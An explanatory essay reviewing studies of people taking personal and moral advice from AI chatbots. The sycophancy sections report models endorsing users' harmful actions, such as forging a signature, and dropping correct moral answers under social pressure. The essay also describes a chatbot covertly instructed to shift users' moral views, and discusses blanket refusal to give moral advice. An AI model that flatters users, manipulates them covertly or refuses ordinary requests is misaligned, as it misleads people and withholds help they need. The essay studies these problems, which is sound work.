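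Many people can ask AI for personal advice even if such requests are a small share of messages, because someone may send a hundred messages about work for every one about her sister. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of LLM users regularly ask for personal advice. Maier and colleagues cite an Ipsos poll in which nearly one in five Britons did so.

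The figures for young people are higher but less consistent. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that nearly a third of American teenagers talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and that nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice. The second figure comes from *Singles in America*, a survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, so it may not apply to young adults with partners. The Pew Research Center found that only 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

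Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although the researchers had told everyone to treat it with caution. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

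These numbers are less remarkable than they seem, because 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. People may say this even when the chatbot recommended something they already planned to do, such as phoning a brother. The study therefore shows that people often report acting in line with a chatbot's advice, but not how often the advice changed what they did.

### The same error across many users

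A popular chatbot that gives bad moral advice could lead many more people into the same mistake than a friend could. These shared mistakes can make a group's decisions worse even when the chatbot improves each member's judgment. Suppose 101 people vote on a moral question, and each, judging independently, is right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual errors mostly cancel out. If everyone instead follows a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each person makes half as many mistakes, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

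This can happen even if most people ignore the chatbot. If a proportion *f* of the group adopts whatever it recommends and the rest judge for themselves, then when the chatbot is wrong, the expected share of people who are right is:

(1 − *f*) × 60%

This falls below half once *f* is greater than one sixth.

Researchers have tested only parts of this argument. Several models share tendencies such as the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found, and the experiments show that advice can change judgments. None of these studies measured whether the moral views of chatbot users are becoming more alike. Maier and colleagues suggest that small differences in AI advice could shift behaviour across a population, but they infer this from the number of users.

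Their own data give some reason to doubt that everyone will get the same advice. ChatGPT's suggestions for how much to donate varied about as much as those of the human advisors (standard deviations of £18.40 and £16.30), apparently because ChatGPT adapted them to each person. But adapting to the user can also expose many people to the same error, as when a chatbot sides with whoever is asking.

### Developers' influence on moral views

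Krügel and colleagues conclude that chatbots give their developers considerable power over users' moral judgments, since the advice influences users and developers largely control what their chatbots recommend. The Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues supports this conclusion, because a chatbot with hidden instructions to shift people's moral ratings succeeded in doing so.

Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can probably sway some users on a chosen question. It is much less clear that a company could change public opinion on a topic such as eating meat, because the effects in everyday dilemmas were modest and users also hear from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots. But critics can't check a chatbot's advice as easily as a newspaper's editorials, because few outsiders see what it tells people in private. Developers may also know a lot about each user. In the study by Luettgau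 and colleagues, giving the model participants' personal details raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Developers can also influence moral views without intending to. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, and if users rate answers that agree with them more highly, training will favour agreement. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened, though they did not test how training changed any model.

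### Loss of moral skill

Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skill through lack of practice. People who ask a chatbot about every hard choice may get worse at noticing what matters in a situation, or at deciding without help. The argument relies mostly on analogy with other skills, such as navigating a city without GPS. If the argument is right, people could lose some of the moral understanding that pessimists about deference consider important, even if the chatbot's advice is good.

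Testing this would require randomly assigning people to use a chatbot for moral problems or do without one, then comparing how well the two groups handle new problems unaided several months later. The closest study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), lasted only five days. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about relationships, including how to set boundaries and repair a strained relationship. For some participants, the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations or their answers to a survey, while for others it had no information about them.

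Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. Akbulut and colleagues also report that asking an AI for advice can influence how willing people say they are to ask others. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the results don't show how five days of thinking about relationships would have affected people without one. Willingness to ask others is also different from the ability to judge for oneself.

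Whether people lose skill probably depends on what the chatbot replaces. Someone who would have thought hard about a problem loses practice, while someone who would have acted on impulse may gain some. The content of the advice matters too. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider their point of view, so they give users little practice in considering other people's views.

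### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

A sycophantic chatbot defers to the user, but it still poses a risk of deference because the user may treat her own opinion, repeated back to her, as a second opinion. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The researchers first compared how often people and 11 models endorsed what someone had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often. On 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum had blamed the poster, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

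Cheng and colleagues' headline claim is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, not a relative increase. The human rate on the forum posts was zero only because the researchers had selected posts that the forum condemned. Maier and colleagues also object that the human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. Cheng and colleagues report that their results held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead. In live chats, Maier and colleagues themselves found that ChatGPT affirmed people's plans much more often than human advisors did.

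Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In Studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts in which the forum had blamed the poster. They read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or criticised it. In Study 3, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do. Participants then rated on scales from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic advice than after critical advice:

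| Study | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a (imagined conflict) | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| 2b (imagined conflict) | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 3 (real conflict) | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, as one would expect, because they knew far more about them than a chatbot could. Average willingness to repair fell by 0.49, or about 10%, which implies a drop from roughly 4.9 to 4.4, still above the midpoint. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. The researchers did not follow up on whether anyone repaired a real relationship.

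The experiments had no neutral group, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from sycophantic advice making people more stubborn and how much from critical advice making them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. The results are therefore also evidence that a critical chatbot can make people more willing to apologise, a possible benefit of AI moral advice.

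Whether that is an improvement depends on who was at fault. The forum had blamed the poster in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the participants' real conflicts in Study 3. Cheng and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately sought ambiguous situations, so some participants who felt less need to apologise may have been right.

### Models that give way to moral pressure

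A chatbot that starts out critical may not stay that way if the user argues. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether nine models would change their answers when told that experts or most people favoured the other one. The models received no new reasons. "Helpful" pressure pointed toward the answer in a standard set of test questions, and "misleading" pressure pointed away from it. These are the average shares of wrong answers that the models corrected and of right answers that they abandoned under strong pressure:

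| Questions | Corrected after helpful pressure | Abandoned after misleading pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones. However, the models' first answers to the moral questions were right only 50.3% of the time, about the same as guessing between two options. If a model's first answer is unrelated to the correct one, there is no reason to expect it to resist misleading pressure more than helpful pressure. The result may therefore reflect how the models handled these test questions rather than a special weakness under moral pressure.

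The study still shows that many models change a moral answer without being given a reason, though the rate varied widely. GPT-4o abandoned 13.1% of its right answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2%. These are older models, and none of them was tested in a long conversation with an upset user.

### Less sycophantic models

A remedy should ideally weaken the influence of bad advice but not good advice. Kim and Flanigan's attempt to make models more independent shows why this is difficult. When they told the models to judge without regard to what others thought, the models abandoned only 16.3% of their right moral answers under pressure, but also corrected only 17.2% of their wrong ones. Asking the models to reason before answering made them yield more often to pressure toward both right and wrong answers, about 51% of the time.

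Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before companies release a model, and developers to train models for users' long-term interests as well as their immediate satisfaction. Their experiments tested neither policy, but they did find that a less sycophantic chatbot made people more willing to repair relationships. However, participants rated the sycophantic advice 9 to 15% higher for quality, and in Studies 2a and 3 they were 13% more willing to return to its source. A company that makes its chatbot more critical may therefore lose users to one that doesn't, which is the main argument for regulation.

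Remedies could also overcorrect. A chatbot trained to find fault with its users would give poor advice to someone whose partner blames her for everything.

### Disclosure and education

Researchers have tested disclosure more than any other remedy, and the results are discouraging. Knowing that advice came from an AI probably weakened its influence somewhat in the trolley experiments, but disclosure had no detectable effect on lying for money. In Study 2b, Cheng and colleagues labelled the same replies as human or AI. The AI label lowered people's trust and their ratings of the replies, but it did not significantly change how much sycophancy affected their judgments.

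Disclosure is easy, and people have an interest in knowing what they are talking to even if it doesn't change their minds. Its main drawback may be that it makes a product seem safer than it is. An "AI" label also omits the most useful warning, that the advisor tends to agree with whoever is asking. Cheng and colleagues suggest warnings or lessons about sycophancy but did not test them.

Krügel and colleagues recommend two kinds of education, neither of which they tested. Digital literacy would teach people how chatbots work, including that they produce plausible text without moral convictions. Ethical literacy would help people develop firm moral views of their own, so that they need less advice.

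The indirect evidence on digital literacy as a remedy is not encouraging. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy persisted after accounting for people's familiarity with AI, and Landes and colleagues found that a chatbot still influenced people after it had just given them absurd advice. A course could work better than casual experience, but people would need to remember the lesson when they read a sensible-looking answer.

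The case for ethical literacy is a little stronger, because in a study in Japan, people who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to change their judgment after ChatGPT argued against it. But firm convictions also make people resist good advice. For example, a man who is certain that he never owes anyone an apology needs to be less certain. Ethics teaching that made people better at weighing reasons would avoid this problem, though it would take far more time than a warning label, and someone would have to decide what to teach.

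### Refusing to take sides

Developers can train chatbots not to give moral advice, as OpenAI seems to have done for a time with the trolley problem. Krügel and colleagues doubt that this would work more widely. Chatbots may fail to recognise a moral problem, and one that always declined would be "fairly useless" because so many everyday decisions involve moral problems. Asking how to word a job advertisement or divide an inheritance can raise a moral question without mentioning morality.

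A chatbot that declines to judge a dispute may still influence it. Cheng and colleagues found that people read neutral replies as approval, so someone who describes getting back at a colleague may think the chatbot approves. An explicit refusal to judge might avoid this, but their experiments did not include one.

Limiting AI advice would do the most harm to people who have no one better to ask. In *When AI Gives Advice*, 210 experts compared LLMs' advice on well-being with the most popular replies on Reddit. They ranked the LLMs' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. Reddit is a low standard compared with a wise friend, but not everyone has such a friend available when they need advice.

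The study by Luettgau and colleagues suggests that the loss might be small in one respect. Two to three weeks after discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o, people scored no higher on measures of well-being than people who had discussed hobbies. But moral advice is often meant to benefit somebody else, such as a person who is owed an apology, and the study did not measure benefits to others.

Blocking only harmful answers would withhold much less help. Luettgau and colleagues used a second model to check each reply before participants saw it. Of GPT-4o's replies, 0.09% were potentially harmful, and without the check about 1% of participants would have seen at least one of them. The checking model was trained on the judgments of clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, so it could catch dangerous advice about medication more easily than unfair advice about a family quarrel.

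### Opposing arguments and Socratic questions

A chatbot could also present the best arguments on several sides and leave the decision to the user. This would remove the bare recommendation, which was enough to influence people in the trolley and laptop experiments. The closest test is Wolff's study of conflicting human and AI advice, which suggests that opposing recommendations can offset each other. But he did not test what happens when the same chatbot argues both sides.

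Balanced arguments can still sway people towards one side. Maier and colleagues point to earlier research in which people chose whichever definition of fairness favoured them, and they expect LLMs could easily supply such self-serving justifications. In the dice experiment, only the advice to lie had a detectable effect, so someone who read both kinds of advice might have found an excuse to lie. Presenting two sides also misleads people when one side is much weaker. For example, a chatbot that gave equal space to the case for hitting a child would be giving bad advice.

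In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), the philosophers Lara and Deckers propose an assistant that would question users about their reasons, point out unclear concepts or faulty logic, and supply relevant facts, while leaving the conclusion to them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai similarly argue in *Rage against the authority machines* (2024) that artificial moral advisors should serve as inspiration to act well, not as authorities. Both proposals respond to the worry about moral deskilling, because the user still has to do the moral thinking.

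None of the experiments covered here compared an assistant that asks questions with one that gives answers. A fair test would measure people's moral understanding as well as their verdicts. It would also check whether the questions steered people, because an assistant could seem neutral, as the chatbot in Hong Kong did, but ask only about the considerations on one side.

Questions also take time, and people who want a quick answer may go elsewhere. For some users the delay would be a serious problem. A woman who asks whether her husband is entitled to stop her seeing her friends should hear that he isn't, and a series of questions about her reasons might leave her less sure of that.
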